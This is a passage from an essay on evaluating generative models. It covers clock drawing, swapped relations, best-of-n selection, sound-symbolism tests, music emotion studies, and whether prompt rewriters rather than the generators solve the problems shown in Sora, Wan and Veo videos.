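The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT 2.5, working from text alone, drew the requested time correctly in all nine pictures on this platform and all 18 on another. Flux.2 Pro, Flux.2 Max and Microsoft's MAI Image 2.5 drew 10:10 on every dial, whatever time the text asked for. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) found a weaker bias toward 10:10 in Flux.2. Across 1,000 pictures with varying target times, 10:10 was the most common reading, at 48.0%.

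MAI Image 2.5 went from no correct pictures to nine out of nine once Cazzaniga attached a drawing of the three dials. So it could place the hands, but had failed somewhere in getting from the written time to their positions. In an earlier pilot, a few pictures had the requested time printed on the dial, for instance in the date window, while the hands stayed at 10:10. Cazzaniga warns that the drawing also changed the style of some clocks, which may have made them easier to draw or read. Two AI models read the dials, and a third model and Cazzaniga settled their disagreements, but no person has yet audited the dials on which the two agreed.

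A model's habits also affect how it draws relations. Fu and colleagues took 30 of their prompts and swapped the subject and object, so that "a tiger chasing a rabbit" became "a rabbit chasing a tiger". DALL-E 3 did significantly worse on the swapped versions. The drop was large for "chasing", "in" and "on", and almost absent for "near" and "touching", where the swap doesn't change the meaning. For "chasing" at least, the reversed scene needs the same two animals and running poses, so it isn't obviously harder to draw.

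### Learning the concept or seeing more examples

When a newer model succeeds where DALL-E 2 failed, it may have learned the relation, or its training data may just cover more cases. Outsiders usually can't check, because companies don't publish the data. Marcus and colleagues complained about this in 2022; the best they could do was run three of their captions through Google's image search. Prompts also become less useful as tests over time. The avocado armchairs spread widely in 2021, so later models have very likely trained on pictures of them, and a good avocado armchair today is hardly evidence of understanding.

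Fu and colleagues used GPT-3 to estimate how probable each prompt was as a sentence, on the theory that improbable sentences describe scenes that are rare in the training data. More probable prompts tended to produce better pictures, but the rank correlation was only 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. They read this as consistent with the view that DALL-E 3 performs poorly on scenes that are rare in its training data, but the correlation is too weak to give that view much support. It isn't strong evidence against the view either, because the probability of a sentence is only a rough guide to the number of matching pictures.

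Random combinations are more informative. GenEval 2 has 40 objects and 18 attributes, which give 720 combinations of one object and one attribute. Two different combinations can be put in order in about half a million ways, before adding a relation or a number. Nobody has photographed most of these scenes, such as the published example of a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo. A model that gets objects and attributes right across a random sample of them can't be relying on a stored picture for each, so it must have some reusable way of drawing bagels and of making things green. The evidence is much weaker for relations, where scores are lower and depend more on which objects are involved. Swapped pairs are therefore a good test, because a model that has learned the relation should do about equally well in both directions, as long as both scenes are equally easy to draw.

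A developer could train a model to draw clocks more easily than rabbits and tigers, because a dial can show only 720 different times to the minute and a simple script could draw them all. The 10:10 problem has been in the press since at least January 2025, so a company had reason to fix it. If OpenAI did so with such training, GPT 2.5's perfect record on three clock times would be expected, and it wouldn't settle whether the model had learned how a clock works. It might have, much as the small network in the previous section moved from memorised sums to a method for addition. A prompt rewriter that merely spelled out the hand positions is a less likely explanation, since Cazzaniga's wording did that for every model and brought no average gain over digits. To tell a rule from a collection of examples, someone who controls the training data would have to leave out certain times and then test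 the model on them.

### Choosing the best of many

OpenAI generated 512 pictures for each caption in its interactive displays of the first DALL-E and showed the 32 that CLIP ranked highest. It disclosed this, but most people who saw the avocado armchairs in the news probably did not know.

Selection can turn a rare accident into a reliable success. If each picture fits with probability r, and the pictures are independent, the chance that at least one of n pictures fits is:

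1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If a generator produces an avocado armchair once in a hundred attempts (r = 0.01), the chance of getting at least one in 512 attempts (n = 512) is 99.4%. Even DALL-E 2's 22.2% success rate becomes 92% if someone can choose from ten pictures. Real samples for one prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so selection usually raises the success rate by less than this, but it still raises it. In the earlier Bayes' rule calculation, selection increases q, the chance that a generator lacking the concept produces a fitting picture, so a success is then very weak evidence that the generator has the concept.

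Choosing the best pictures requires recognising which ones match the description. CLIP was used for this with the first DALL-E, so the displayed armchairs are partly a result of CLIP's ability to match pictures to text. A useful control would be to generate 512 pictures for plain "an armchair" and use CLIP to pick those closest to "an avocado armchair". If some of the selected pictures looked like avocados, the original display would be much less impressive.

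Newer systems build selection into the product. *Look Back to Move Forward* (2026) describes a planner that can generate or edit an image up to five times and then submit the one it selects. Using a Qwen model, the system scored 84.3 on GenEval 2's geometric-mean measure, almost double the 44.6 of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. This is an improvement for users, who only want one good picture. Marcus and colleagues similarly accepted that graphic artists can judge a generator by its best image out of ten or a hundred. But the score measures the planner and generator together, so it doesn't show how often the generator would have been right the first time.

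Training can have a similar effect if it uses the benchmark's judge. *CAST* rewards a generator with the same frozen model that later grades it, although on different prompts. Over many rounds, the generator learns to make pictures that this judge accepts, including any the judge accepts by mistake. Conwell and Ullman avoided both problems by having people judge the first 18 images. Cazzaniga generated one image per request and kept them all, so his 34% is a rate for single attempts.

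## Whether viewers and listeners can recover the concept from the output

Conwell and Ullman's 169 judges knew each prompt when they picked the images that matched it, which may have influenced what they saw. Researchers can remove this influence with a blind recovery test, in which people see or hear the output without its prompt and try to identify the prompt.

Usually they choose from a list, because free guesses are hard to score. With k options, someone who learns nothing from the output will be right 1/k of the time on average. If p is the share of correct answers, a standard correction for guessing is:

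s = (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Here s is the share of answers that people would have to know to get the observed score if they guessed all the others. With two options, 73% correct gives s = 0.46, and 55% correct gives s = 0.10.

People can read meaning into an output that doesn't convey it, so their accuracy needs to be compared with chance. Suppose a generator makes four slow piano pieces, for grief, homesickness, a rainy afternoon and old age, and listeners choose among those four prompts for each piece. A listener who hears grief in every piece will be right once in four, which is chance. To do better, listeners have to hear differences between the pieces that match the differences between the prompts.

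The score also depends on which wrong answers the viewer is offered. Even a bad picture of a carnation is easy to tell from a bicycle, but it is harder to tell from a peony. A blind test also can't show how the concept got into the picture. A generator that reproduced a memorised photograph of carnations would pass, and so would one that printed the word "carnation" across a blank page. The test addresses only one of the four rival explanations of a fitting output, which is that the viewer supplies the meaning.

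### Spiky words and round words

When people see a jagged shape and a rounded one and have to decide which is "kiki" and which is "bouba", about 95% call the jagged one "kiki". Linguists call this link between sound and meaning *sound symbolism*. Invented words are useful for testing image generators because they have no dictionary meaning, so nobody can say in advance whether a picture of a "kitaki" is right or wrong.

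Alper and Averbuch-Elor (2023), in *Kiki or Bouba?*, tested whether Stable Diffusion makes the same link from spelling alone. They sorted letters by the sounds they usually stand for in English. The sharp group had p, t, k, s, h, x, e and i, the round group had b, d, g, m, n, l, o and u, and both could use a. Every word had three syllables, the last repeating the first, as in "kitaki" or "bodubo". Each group had 18 possible syllables, which gave 324 words. Stable Diffusion drew 50 pictures for each word from prompts such as "a 3D rendering of a kitaki shaped object".

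To score the pictures, they defined a direction in CLIP's vector space that runs from round to sharp. They put ten sharp adjectives ("spiky", "jagged") and ten round ones ("plump", "curved") into a similar prompt, encoded each as a vector a of length 1, and subtracted one group from the other:

w = Σ a (sharp adjectives) − Σ a (round adjectives)

The score of an invented word is the cosine similarity between its average picture vector v and this direction:

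γ = cos(v, w)

A higher γ means the pictures are closer to the sharp end. If you draw one sharp word and one round word at random, the sharp word has the higher γ 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Three other image generators showed a weaker effect, at 59% to 63%.

In the user study, which served as the blind recovery test, participants saw two pictures and two invented words and decided which word went with which picture. Each person answered 20 questions. One group saw only pictures made from "kiki" and "bouba", and the other saw pictures made from the longer invented words.

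| Words | People | Correct | Correct among people new to the effect | Estimate from a statistical model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Kiki" and "bouba" | 100 | 73% | 70% | 89% |
| Longer invented words | 75 | 55% | 56% | 78% |

The last column adjusts for differences between people and between questions, but the raw percentages are safer to rely on. The statistical model included a separate effect for each question, and the overall figure from such a model can describe a single reference question instead of the average question. This may be why the adjusted figure is 78% when people scored 55%.

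People could tell kiki pictures from bouba pictures fairly well, but did only slightly better than chance on the other pictures. About half of the people who judged the kiki and bouba pictures had already heard of the kiki-bouba effect, but the other half did almost as well.

A low score may partly reflect viewers' inconsistency in matching words to shapes. With two options, the corrected score s is roughly the product of a score for how reliably the pictures have the expected shapes and a score for how reliably people match such words to ideal shapes. For "kiki" and "bouba", 95% agreement on ideal shapes gives people a score of 0.90. The pictures' score would then be 0.46 / 0.90 = 0.51, which means that the sharper picture went with the expected word in about 76% of pairs. Human agreement is probably lower for words like "hatiha" and "gunogu". If it were 75%, the sharper picture would go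 with the expected word in about 60% of pairs. Asking the same people to match the words to drawn shapes would have measured their agreement directly.

### CLIP as both guide and judge

The experiment used CLIP's text encoder to process prompts for Stable Diffusion, its image encoder to score the pictures, and CLIP again to select the pictures that people saw. Suppose that CLIP's text vector for "kitaki" lies slightly towards "jagged". The generator could then add some faint texture that CLIP's image encoder also places near "jagged", although no person would call the object sharp. The score γ would rise without any visible change in shape.

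This can't be the whole explanation, because people in the user study beat chance without using CLIP vectors. But the visible effect may be much smaller than CLIP's 74% suggests. Some of the gap between people and CLIP is expected, because γ averages 50 pictures and each person saw only one picture per word.

For each word, the survey used CLIP to pick the picture closest to the average of its batch of 50, which meant a typical picture rather than the spikiest one. This reduces the concern about selection, but a typical picture may still be easier to match than a random one. If so, 55% is slightly too high as a rate for single attempts.

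Alper and Averbuch-Elor also compared the pictures with a standard corner-detection program, which required neither people nor CLIP. It found an average of 12.75 corners in pictures from sharp words and 11.47 in pictures from round ones. With 32,400 pictures, this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is very small. Their test statistic implies that the number of corners typically varied by nine or ten within each group, so the two groups overlap almost completely.

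None of these checks shows which part of the system made the link. CLIP's text encoder separated the two kinds of word 77% of the time before Stable Diffusion generated any images, so the image model may only have reproduced the encoder's distinction.

The results probably don't come from memorised pictures from the psychology experiment. Alper and Averbuch-Elor searched about two billion captions from the dataset family used to train these models and found only 12 that mentioned both of the experiment's words. Prompts that asked for the experiment by name produced nothing coherent. It is harder to rule out the influence of real words that the invented words resemble. "Donudo", for example, produced something like a doughnut. Alper and Averbuch-Elor removed such words from the survey by hand, but the remaining words could still resemble real ones too weakly for anyone to think of removing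 them.

### Retests that found little or no effect

Verhoef, Shahrasbi and Kouwenhoven (2024), in *What does Kiki look like?*, reversed the task. They gave four models jagged and curved shapes and tested which invented syllables the models preferred for each. Some of the 17 pairs of shapes came from experiments with people, and the researchers made the others by joining random points with straight lines or curves.

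When the researchers considered only the best single syllable for each shape, CLIP and GPT-4o both tended to match syllables to shapes as people do. CLIP's effect was no longer significant when they compared its scores for all the syllables. The other two models, ViLT and BLIP2, showed no such effect in either analysis. When GPT-4o had to make up a two-syllable word, it answered "nohmoh" in 25 of 33 trials, 12 times for jagged shapes and 13 times for curved ones.

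Verhoef and colleagues avoided showing people two shapes with two words because the contrast primes them to notice the difference and match accordingly. The user study of Stable Diffusion used this same arrangement.

Priming people to look for roundness doesn't undermine the user study, though, because it doesn't change the pictures. If the two kinds of picture didn't differ, people would still be right only half the time.

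In *Cross-modal Associations in Vision and Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, Shahrasbi and Verhoef (2025) tested two versions of CLIP more strictly. CLIP passed a trial only if it matched both the jagged and the curved shape in a pair to the right kind of word, which lowered chance performance to 25%. With ordinary adjectives such as "spiky" and "round", CLIP succeeded about 80% of the time, so it could tell the shapes apart. With invented words, including those from the 2023 study, it mostly performed at chance.

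The closest repeat of the original experiment, Iida and Funakura's *Investigating Iconicity in Vision-and-Language Models* (2024), used the same scoring method with Japanese versions of Stable Diffusion and CLIP. The picture scores put sharp and round words in the expected order 51% of the time for Stable Diffusion and 43% for CLIP, which is no effect or a slight one in the wrong direction.

The 2023 study went from a word to a picture, while the two CLIP retests went from a picture to a word and involved no image generator. The studies also used different versions of CLIP. The version Verhoef and colleagues tested had 151 million parameters in total, fewer than half as many as the text encoder alone in the 2023 study.

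The methods also differ in how small an effect they can detect. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that CLIP kept choosing the same few words whatever the shape. If a model strongly prefers one word, a slight tendency towards sharp words for sharp shapes won't change its first choice, but an average over 648 words can detect it. So CLIP may well have an association between letters and shapes that is too weak to decide an individual match.

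In the Japanese study, the summed vectors for round and sharp adjectives were almost the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.98, compared with 0.93 in English. If the two sums had equal length, the difference between them would be about half as large as in English, and Iida and Funakura doubt whether this difference represents roundness and sharpness well enough. They also didn't test the pictures on viewers, so it is unknown whether people could have matched them to their words.

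Still, their results suggest that the English effect may have come from vocabulary. The Japanese models placed p towards the round end and g towards the sharp end, the reverse of the English grouping, possibly because Japanese has words such as *pocha-pocha* (chubby) and *gotsu-gotsu* (rugged). Two English encoders trained only on text separated the invented words about as well as CLIP did, at 76% and 74%, though two smaller ones were near chance. A model apparently doesn't need pictures to learn that words with certain letters tend to mean round things.

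Japanese speakers, however, match "bouba" and "kiki" to the usual shapes at least as reliably as English speakers do. If the models associated these sounds with shapes as people do, the Japanese models should have shown the effect too.

### When the famous pair is no longer a test

In *With Ears to See and Eyes to Hear*, Loakman, Li and Lin (2024) had models choose names for pictures of spiky and rounded things, and compared the choices with the majority view of ten people. The models agreed with people more often than the 50% expected by chance in only a few cases. They did better on size, where people tend to give names like "Mil" to small things and "Mal" to large ones. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 90% of the time for some pairs of names. Telling the models that the task was about sound symbolism usually helped, which suggests that some of them had the association but weren't using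 it.

In *Hearing Like Humans?*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) played recordings of "bouba" and "kiki" to four more recent models that accept both sound and images. Gemini 3.5 Flash chose the expected shape every time in the ten languages they analysed. Speakers of those languages did so 81% of the time for "bouba" and 62% for "kiki".

Gemini got a perfect score on two famous invented words, but its ratings of 536 others had a correlation of only 0.39 with human ratings. The ratings were consistent enough to allow a correlation of about 0.84. Tsai and colleagues think Gemini probably recognised the two famous words and knew which shapes go with them. Gemini judged shapes almost exactly as people do when there was no sound, so poor vision doesn't explain the low correlation.

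The results also show why both words have to be scored, since one word alone can suggest a strong effect. MiniCPM-o-4.5, another of the models, called "bouba" rounded in 90% of trials, but it also called "kiki" rounded in 84%. Averaged over the two words, it was right 53% of the time.

### Emotion in generated music

Researchers often describe musical emotion on two scales, arousal (how energetic it is) and valence (how pleasant it is). Dividing each scale into high and low gives four broad moods. *Story2MIDI* (2025) describes a system that turns a text into music with a matching emotion, and reports a listening study with four participants.

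| What listeners judged | Correct | Chance | Corrected for guessing (s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arousal | 70% | 50% | 0.40 |
| Valence | 53% | 50% | 0.06 |
| Both together | 40% | 25% | 0.20 |

All three scores are above chance, but the valence score, at 53%, is only slightly above it. Distinguishing 53% from chance with reasonable confidence would take about 1,100 independent judgements, and the study had only four listeners. The 40% score for getting both right adds little, since someone who was right on arousal 70% of the time and on valence 53% of the time, independently, would get both right 37% of the time. So listeners may have heard whether a piece was energetic or calm without hearing whether it was happy or sad. *Story2MIDI* calls the study preliminary and recommends a more diverse group of listeners.

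Even if listeners identified every mood correctly, this would be little evidence that they could recover the story. A tale about a funeral and one about homesickness could both be reduced to low arousal and low valence, and listeners couldn't tell from the mood which tale the music came from. In a separate check, the developers replaced the text with a label for one of the four moods, and the music still had about the right measured properties, so the music-writing part of the system can work from a mood alone.

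A larger, preregistered study from the same year, *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025), gave each of its 152 participants four one-minute instrumental clips, two by people and two by AI, meant to be either calming or upbeat. Participants tended to find the human music more effective at producing the intended emotion but to prefer the AI music. Because the clips were instrumental, lyrics couldn't give the emotion away. But this wasn't a blind recovery test, because participants rated the music's emotional effect and didn't have to identify an unknown prompt. A clip can calm people who wouldn't have guessed that the prompt asked for calming music.

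### Minor keys and other conventions

Western listeners learn from songs and film scores that slow music in a minor key is usually sad. A music generator can learn the same thing from captioned recordings. If it responds to "grief" with a minor key and a slow tempo, listeners will probably recognize the music as sad, even though the generator only needed to associate the word with those two features.

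Human composers also rely on conventions such as using slow tempos and minor keys for sadness, so using them doesn't show a lack of understanding. But a blind test with options such as "sad" and "happy" can't distinguish a generator that only follows the convention from one that can do more. A better test would offer closer options, such as grief and homesickness. If listeners could tell them apart when both pieces were slow and in a minor key, the convention alone wouldn't explain their success. Another test could request grief in a major key, or at a fast tempo, and check whether listeners still recognize it. Human composers should attempt the same requests, because some may be impossible for anyone.

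Even if researchers find a minor key or a slow tempo represented in a music generator's activations, they still need listeners' judgments to show that the music expresses anything more specific than sadness.

Neither of these two music studies tested whether listeners could identify a scene, an image or the theme of a lyric. They also didn't test whether a melody depicts the meaning of its words, as when a composer sets "climbing" to rising notes. A controlled test would need to remove the words from the song, because they could reveal the theme and a language model may have written them. Researchers could play the melody alone on a piano and ask listeners which of four lyrics it was written for. All four should have the same mood and number of syllables, so that listeners can't choose by mood or by how well the words fit the tune.

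Tests of song generators should also use new lyrics. Research from 2025 found that these models can return a famous song when given words that only sound like its lyrics. A listener who recognised the tune could then name its theme from memory, even if nothing in the melody conveyed it.

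## Which component recognised the concept

A correct answer in a generated video doesn't show which part of the system worked it out. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, faced this problem when it tested Sora 2, OpenAI's 2025 video model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora 2 answers science questions directly in its generated videos*, Epoch took ten random questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and asked Sora for a video of a professor holding up the answer's letter on a sheet of paper. Sora scored 55%, compared with 72% for the language model GPT-5. Guessing among four options would give about 25%.

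Ten questions give only a rough score. In its regular GPQA evaluation, Epoch AI measured 84.5% for GPT-5, well above 72%. Sora's 55% was closer to its result on a larger set of questions. *Thinking with Video* (Tong, Mou and colleagues, 2025) tested Sora on 198 GPQA Diamond questions, and it said the right answer aloud 57.6% of the time.

Epoch itself pointed out the bigger problem that a prompt rewriter could have added the answer to the prompt. HunyuanVideo and other systems rewrite prompts, though The Decoder notes that nobody had confirmed that Sora did. If the video model was asked for a professor holding up the letter C, it didn't need to know any science to show the right answer.

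### Right answers under bad working

Tong and colleagues tested Sora 2 on 1,453 questions from benchmarks made for language models. Each request included the question both as text and as an image. For maths problems, they asked for a video of someone solving the problem step by step on a whiteboard and then saying the final answer. GPT-4o judged the last frame and a transcript of the audio separately. In a check of 173 responses, it judged 89.6% of the frames and 97.7% of the transcripts correctly.

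Sora's spoken answers were right for 98.9% of 185 school word problems from the GSM8K benchmark and 92% of 100 harder problems from MATH-500. The last frame of the video showed the right answer for 75.7% and 67% of them, respectively. GPT-5 scored 100% and 99% on the same problems.

Sora might have memorised these problems, since both benchmarks are public. To test this, Tong and colleagues had language models write new problems with the same structure but different numbers. Sora's spoken answers were right for 100% of the new GSM8K problems and 91% of the new MATH-500 ones. Memorised answers can't explain these results. But a language model placed before the generator would also solve the new problems, so this test doesn't show which component did the arithmetic.

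The whiteboards are more informative. Tong and colleagues examined 115 videos in which both the last frame and the audio gave the right answer. Only 16 (13.91%) showed a fully correct solution, while 50 (43.48%) had unreadable working or wrong logic. The rest had correct logic with writing errors, lacked necessary working, or answered questions that needed no working.

Correct final answers alongside nonsensical working suggest that the video model may have copied the answers. If a rewriter had put the full solution into Sora's prompt, the model would only have had to copy it, and a short final answer is easier to copy than several lines of algebra. But the model might also have worked out the answer internally and been bad at writing down the steps. Testing the model without the rewriter would be the direct way to find out.

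### Switching off the rewriter in Wan 2.5

Tong and colleagues couldn't test Sora with and without prompt rewriting, but they could test Wan 2.5, an Alibaba video model with a setting for it. They ran Wan 2.5 both ways on questions from GSM8K, MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects) and MMMU (university-level questions that include pictures).

| Benchmark | Last frame, rewriter on | Last frame, rewriter off | Audio, rewriter on | Audio, rewriter off |
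| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 78.4% | 0% | 31.9% | 0% |
| MMLU | 74.1% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| MMMU | 47% | 2% | 14% | 0% |

One of the school problems shows how this happens. A park has six girls and twice as many boys, and the task is to find the total number of kids. The original prompt specified a solution on a whiteboard, with the final answer written at the end. The rewriter replaced it with a description of a hand writing "Girls = 6", then "Boys = 2 × 6 = 12", then the total of 18, after which a voice says the answer is 18. With the rewriter off, the video ended with "(final answer)", a placeholder from the original prompt, instead of the number.

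This is strong evidence about Wan because only one component changed, while the generator, the questions and the judge stayed the same, and almost every correct answer disappeared. The rewritten prompt in the example also contains the whole solution, so it's clear what the rewriter contributed. Wan still used its text encoder when the rewriter was off. The encoder's vectors may have carried information about the solution, but none of it appeared on the whiteboard.

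But the zeros don't measure the generator's knowledge. Random guessing on four-option questions would get about a quarter right, so a score of 0% on MMLU suggests that most of the videos gave no readable answer. Switching off the rewriter removed the solution, but it also removed the clear description of what to draw. A fairer control would keep that description and leave out the answer, such as by asking for a hand that writes the total number of kids. Another would put a wrong answer, such as 19 kids, in the rewritten prompt, and a video that showed 19 would show that the generator was copying.

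The evidence for Sora is only indirect. Tong and colleagues suspect, probably rightly, that its answers to text questions come from a prompt rewriter. Wan's outputs show that a rewriter can produce such answers, and the faulty working in Sora's videos is consistent with poor copying. OpenAI's image tool also revises prompts automatically. But Wan and Sora are different systems, and Sora has no switch for turning off a rewriter, so nobody outside OpenAI can test this directly. Even turning it off might not settle the question if Sora's text encoder is itself a large language model.

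The suspicion also weakens the main conclusion of *Thinking with Video*, that video generation is a promising way for models to reason in text and pictures together. If a language model solved the maths problems before the video began, the scores on those problems don't support that conclusion.

The same doubt applies to comparisons between products. In a smaller test with 250 text questions, Google's Veo 3.1 gave the right spoken answer to 93.3% of the GSM8K problems, while Seedance 1.0 Pro got nothing right on any text benchmark. The difference could come from the video models, or one product might have a better rewriter.

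### Puzzles with answers that are hard to put into words

A rewriter can only pass on text, which can easily convey the number 18 but not the exact spot where two lines meet. Visual puzzles are therefore a better test of the generator. Tong and colleagues made 1,050 of them, in 21 types. Each puzzle shows a geometric figure with five marked options. In one type, Sora has to extend three lines and mark the point where they meet in red.

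Sora's answer to each puzzle was scored in three ways: by the letter spoken in the audio, the option marked in the last frame, and a vote over frames taken throughout the video. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the same puzzles in text. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Puzzle | Sora 2, spoken | Sora 2, last frame | Sora 2, vote over frames | Best of the three language models |
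| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where three lines meet | 22% | 70% | 88% | 22% |
| Which arc continues another | 12% | 56% | 68% | 20% |
| Midpoint between two circles | 22% | 48% | 64% | 66% |
| Reflection of a point in a line | 18% | 22% | 22% | 30% |
| All 21 types | 28% | 33.4% | 40.2% | 35.1% |

Sora seems to have found the answer to this puzzle through the drawing itself. Its pictures were more accurate than its speech, the reverse of the maths problems. If a prompt rewriter had worked out where the three lines meet, it could most easily have passed on the answer by putting the letter into the spoken line, but the spoken letter was right only about as often as a guess. The language models also did no better than chance on this puzzle, so a similar model rewriting Sora's prompts probably couldn't have solved it.

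This holds only for a few types of puzzle. Across all 21 types, the vote scored 40.2%, about what a model would get by knowing a quarter of the answers and guessing the rest. Sora's lead over the language models also depends on the scoring, because its last frames scored 33.4%, below Claude Sonnet 4.5's 35.1%. Sora was also told to extend the lines, whereas the language models were only asked which option was the intersection.

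Tong and colleagues also tested patterns with a missing piece, such as a grid in which one cell has lost its colour. Sora got 66.2% of these right and GPT-5 got 86.8%, so a prompt rewriter could have supplied many of Sora's answers. People also judged Sora on the frame closest to the correct solution, and picking that frame requires already knowing the solution.

Mazes are harder to solve by accident. Sora had to draw an unbroken red path between two dots without touching a wall. It solved 20 of 50 square mazes, while the three language models solved none, so the generator probably found those paths itself. But it failed all 50 mazes made of hexagons and all 50 circular ones, perhaps because it had seen many square mazes and few of the others. Drawing errors may also have contributed, since a path that touches a curved wall fails even if the route is right.

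### Veo 3 and its rewriter

The best-known claims about reasoning in video models concern Google's Veo 3. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Google DeepMind gave the model a picture, which became the first frame, and a written instruction. They analysed 18,384 videos from 62 tasks that they judged by eye and seven whose results they measured. They concluded that Veo 3 could handle many tasks zero-shot (without training on the particular task), from finding edges to solving mazes.

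"Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners" tested the public version of Veo, which includes a language model that rewrites the prompt. The paper treats the rewriter and the video generator as a single "black-box entity" and acknowledges that some solutions, such as a Sudoku, probably came from the language model. It also reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve three important tasks from the picture alone: solving mazes, steering a robot to a coloured area, and completing a symmetrical pattern.

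This test does the opposite of the Wan experiment, removing the generator and leaving a language model by itself. That is a good way to rule out the possibility that the rewriter solved the task and the generator only drew the result. But it doesn't show that the generator could have done the task without help. The rewriter might have contributed a clearer instruction, and Veo's performance depends heavily on wording. When Wiedemer and colleagues tried different prompts for the symmetry task, the best and worst were 40 percentage points apart for familiar shapes and 64 for random patterns.

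The obvious next step is to turn the rewriter off, but outsiders seem unable to do this for Veo 3. Google Cloud's *Turn off Veo on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's prompt rewriter* gives instructions only for the older Veo 2, and Runware, which also offers Veo, says prompt enhancement is always active in Veo 3. Google's system returns the rewritten prompt only when the original has fewer than 30 words, so researchers can't always check whether the rewritten version contains the answer.

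Some of the measured tasks provide better evidence about the generator than others. Wiedemer and colleagues asked Veo to cover each object in a photograph with a flat colour, then scored how well the coloured areas overlapped the true outlines, with 1 being perfect. Veo 3 scored 0.74 on 50 easy pictures, using the best frame from ten attempts. No rewriter could describe a dog's outline in words precisely enough to achieve this, so the video model must have located the objects itself. In another task, Veo had to line up all the animals in a picture, and at least one of ten attempts had the right number up to 93% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because a rewriter can easily supply a number.

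Mazes fall in between, since a route can be put into words, but only awkwardly. Veo 3 solved 78% of mazes on a 5×5 grid within ten attempts, compared with 14% for Veo 2. A generator with only a 14% chance of solving a maze on each independent attempt would also reach 78% in ten tries, so the figure doesn't mean that Veo 3 usually solves a maze on a single attempt. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than Veo on small mazes given as text characters but worse on 9×9 ones, and it generally struggled with mazes given as pictures.

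nuefunnel's blog post *Wan vs Sora vs Veo 3* informally tested Wan 2.2 and Sora 2 on many of the original study's prompts. All three models did well on tasks such as finding and editing objects, but Veo 3 was consistently better at reasoning. The blogger called it an open question whether the model or its rewriter was responsible. The comparison is weak evidence because it used fewer attempts per task than the original study and some Sora videos were missing.

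### The case against video models as reasoners

*Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) answered its title question with "not yet". The benchmark has 59 tasks in 12 categories, including geometry, counting and medical images. Six models each made six videos per task, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the videos from 0 to 4. Sora 2 had the highest average, 1.72, and the main version of Veo 3 averaged 1.45. Averaged across the models, scores were highest for keeping the picture stable and lowest for following the instructions, where no model scored above 0.59. Guo and colleagues concluded that the models mostly replay patterns from their training data.

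The two studies differ more in their conclusions than in their results. Wiedemer and colleagues took any success rate above zero as a sign that Veo has an ability, and a rate near one as a sign that it is reliable. Guo and colleagues looked for reliability. In their tests, Veo 3 could follow a short path with few branches but failed on long ones, and when asked to handle a particular object, it sometimes generated a new cucumber instead. A system can have an ability that it uses only occasionally, but with only twelve attempts per task, it is harder to tell such an ability from luck.

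The second study used Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade videos of mazes, which is a weakness because the model couldn't reliably solve mazes from a picture. Checking a path is easier than finding one, but human scores would be more convincing.

Wiedemer and colleagues call Veo's performance a lower bound on its true capabilities, citing Firestone's distinction between performance and competence. That is fair for the system as a whole, since a better prompt might have raised a low score. It doesn't hold for the video generator, because when a rewriter supplies the answer, the score overstates what the generator can do.

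Guo and colleagues kept hints to the answer out of their own prompts, but a rewriter might have added some, so their scores also measure whole systems. Some failures can still be traced to a component. Veo 3 did badly on medical images when the instructions used medical terms. A language model such as Gemini can almost certainly define those terms, so the problem was probably finding the named structure in the picture.

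Later tests have given similar results. The Decoder reports on VBVR-Bench, a benchmark whose tasks each have one solution and cannot be solved from a single still image. People scored 0.974, Sora 2 0.546 and Veo 3.1 0.480. Video models also have trouble with physical laws, and researchers can study this problem more cleanly by controlling the training data.

### Suno's lyrics and style cues

Music services can split the work in the same way. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Suno's Mikey Shulman*, Shulman, Suno's chief executive, explained how the company handles a request for an upbeat '90s hip-hop track about a road trip. He said that language models write the lyrics based on "road trip", and Suno then expands "'90s hip hop" into more detailed style cues. A separate model produces the sound from the lyrics and cues. According to Sequoia's summary, Suno chose autoregression over diffusion,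 which contradicts Stewart's guess that it combines the two.

So when a listener learns from the words that the song is about a road trip, the language model that wrote them supplied that theme. A driving beat wouldn't show that the sound model had used the meaning of the lyrics, because the style cues "upbeat" and "hip hop" would produce that beat anyway. A listening test without the words would therefore also have to keep the style cues fixed.

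Shulman also said that the sound model doesn't know there are vocals and instruments, or which instruments there are. He meant that Suno doesn't build musical knowledge into the model, because a model restricted to the 12 tones of Western music could never produce anything else. The model could still have learned about tones and instruments from recordings.

### Credit to the system or the part

Assessing the components of these systems separately may seem unfair, because people use the whole product. According to the systems reply to Searle, a whole can also understand something that none of its parts does. A person who draws a carnation for Mother's Day uses different brain areas to remember the flower and to move the pencil, and we don't say that she fails to understand because the area that moves her hand doesn't process the meaning of the holiday.

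The whole system is what matters to someone who only wants a correct video, and Wan 2.5 with its rewriter gets 78.4% of the school problems right on screen. But if the whole system gets the credit, the video adds little evidence of understanding, because language models can already do this maths in text. The three that Tong and colleagues tested each answered at least 98.9% of the same problems correctly. Wan's generator showed no sign of being able to do the maths without the language model, so the video is mainly evidence that Wan can depict writing on a whiteboard.

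The parts also need to share information. A person who has just marked point C as the place where three lines meet can say "C". Sora 2 marked the right point in the last frame of 70% of its videos but said the right letter in only 22%, even though it spoke the answers to school maths problems almost perfectly. It is therefore hard to credit the system as a whole with knowing where the lines meet, although its drawing shows that knowledge.

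Which of the two to credit also depends on the claim. Jones and the two grandmasters whose moves he copies play brilliant chess as a system, but that is no reason to expect Jones to play well without them. Similarly, the claim that video models can reason is about what a network can learn from video. If it is true, the generator should still do well with a weaker rewriter or none, so the evidence has to come from the generator.

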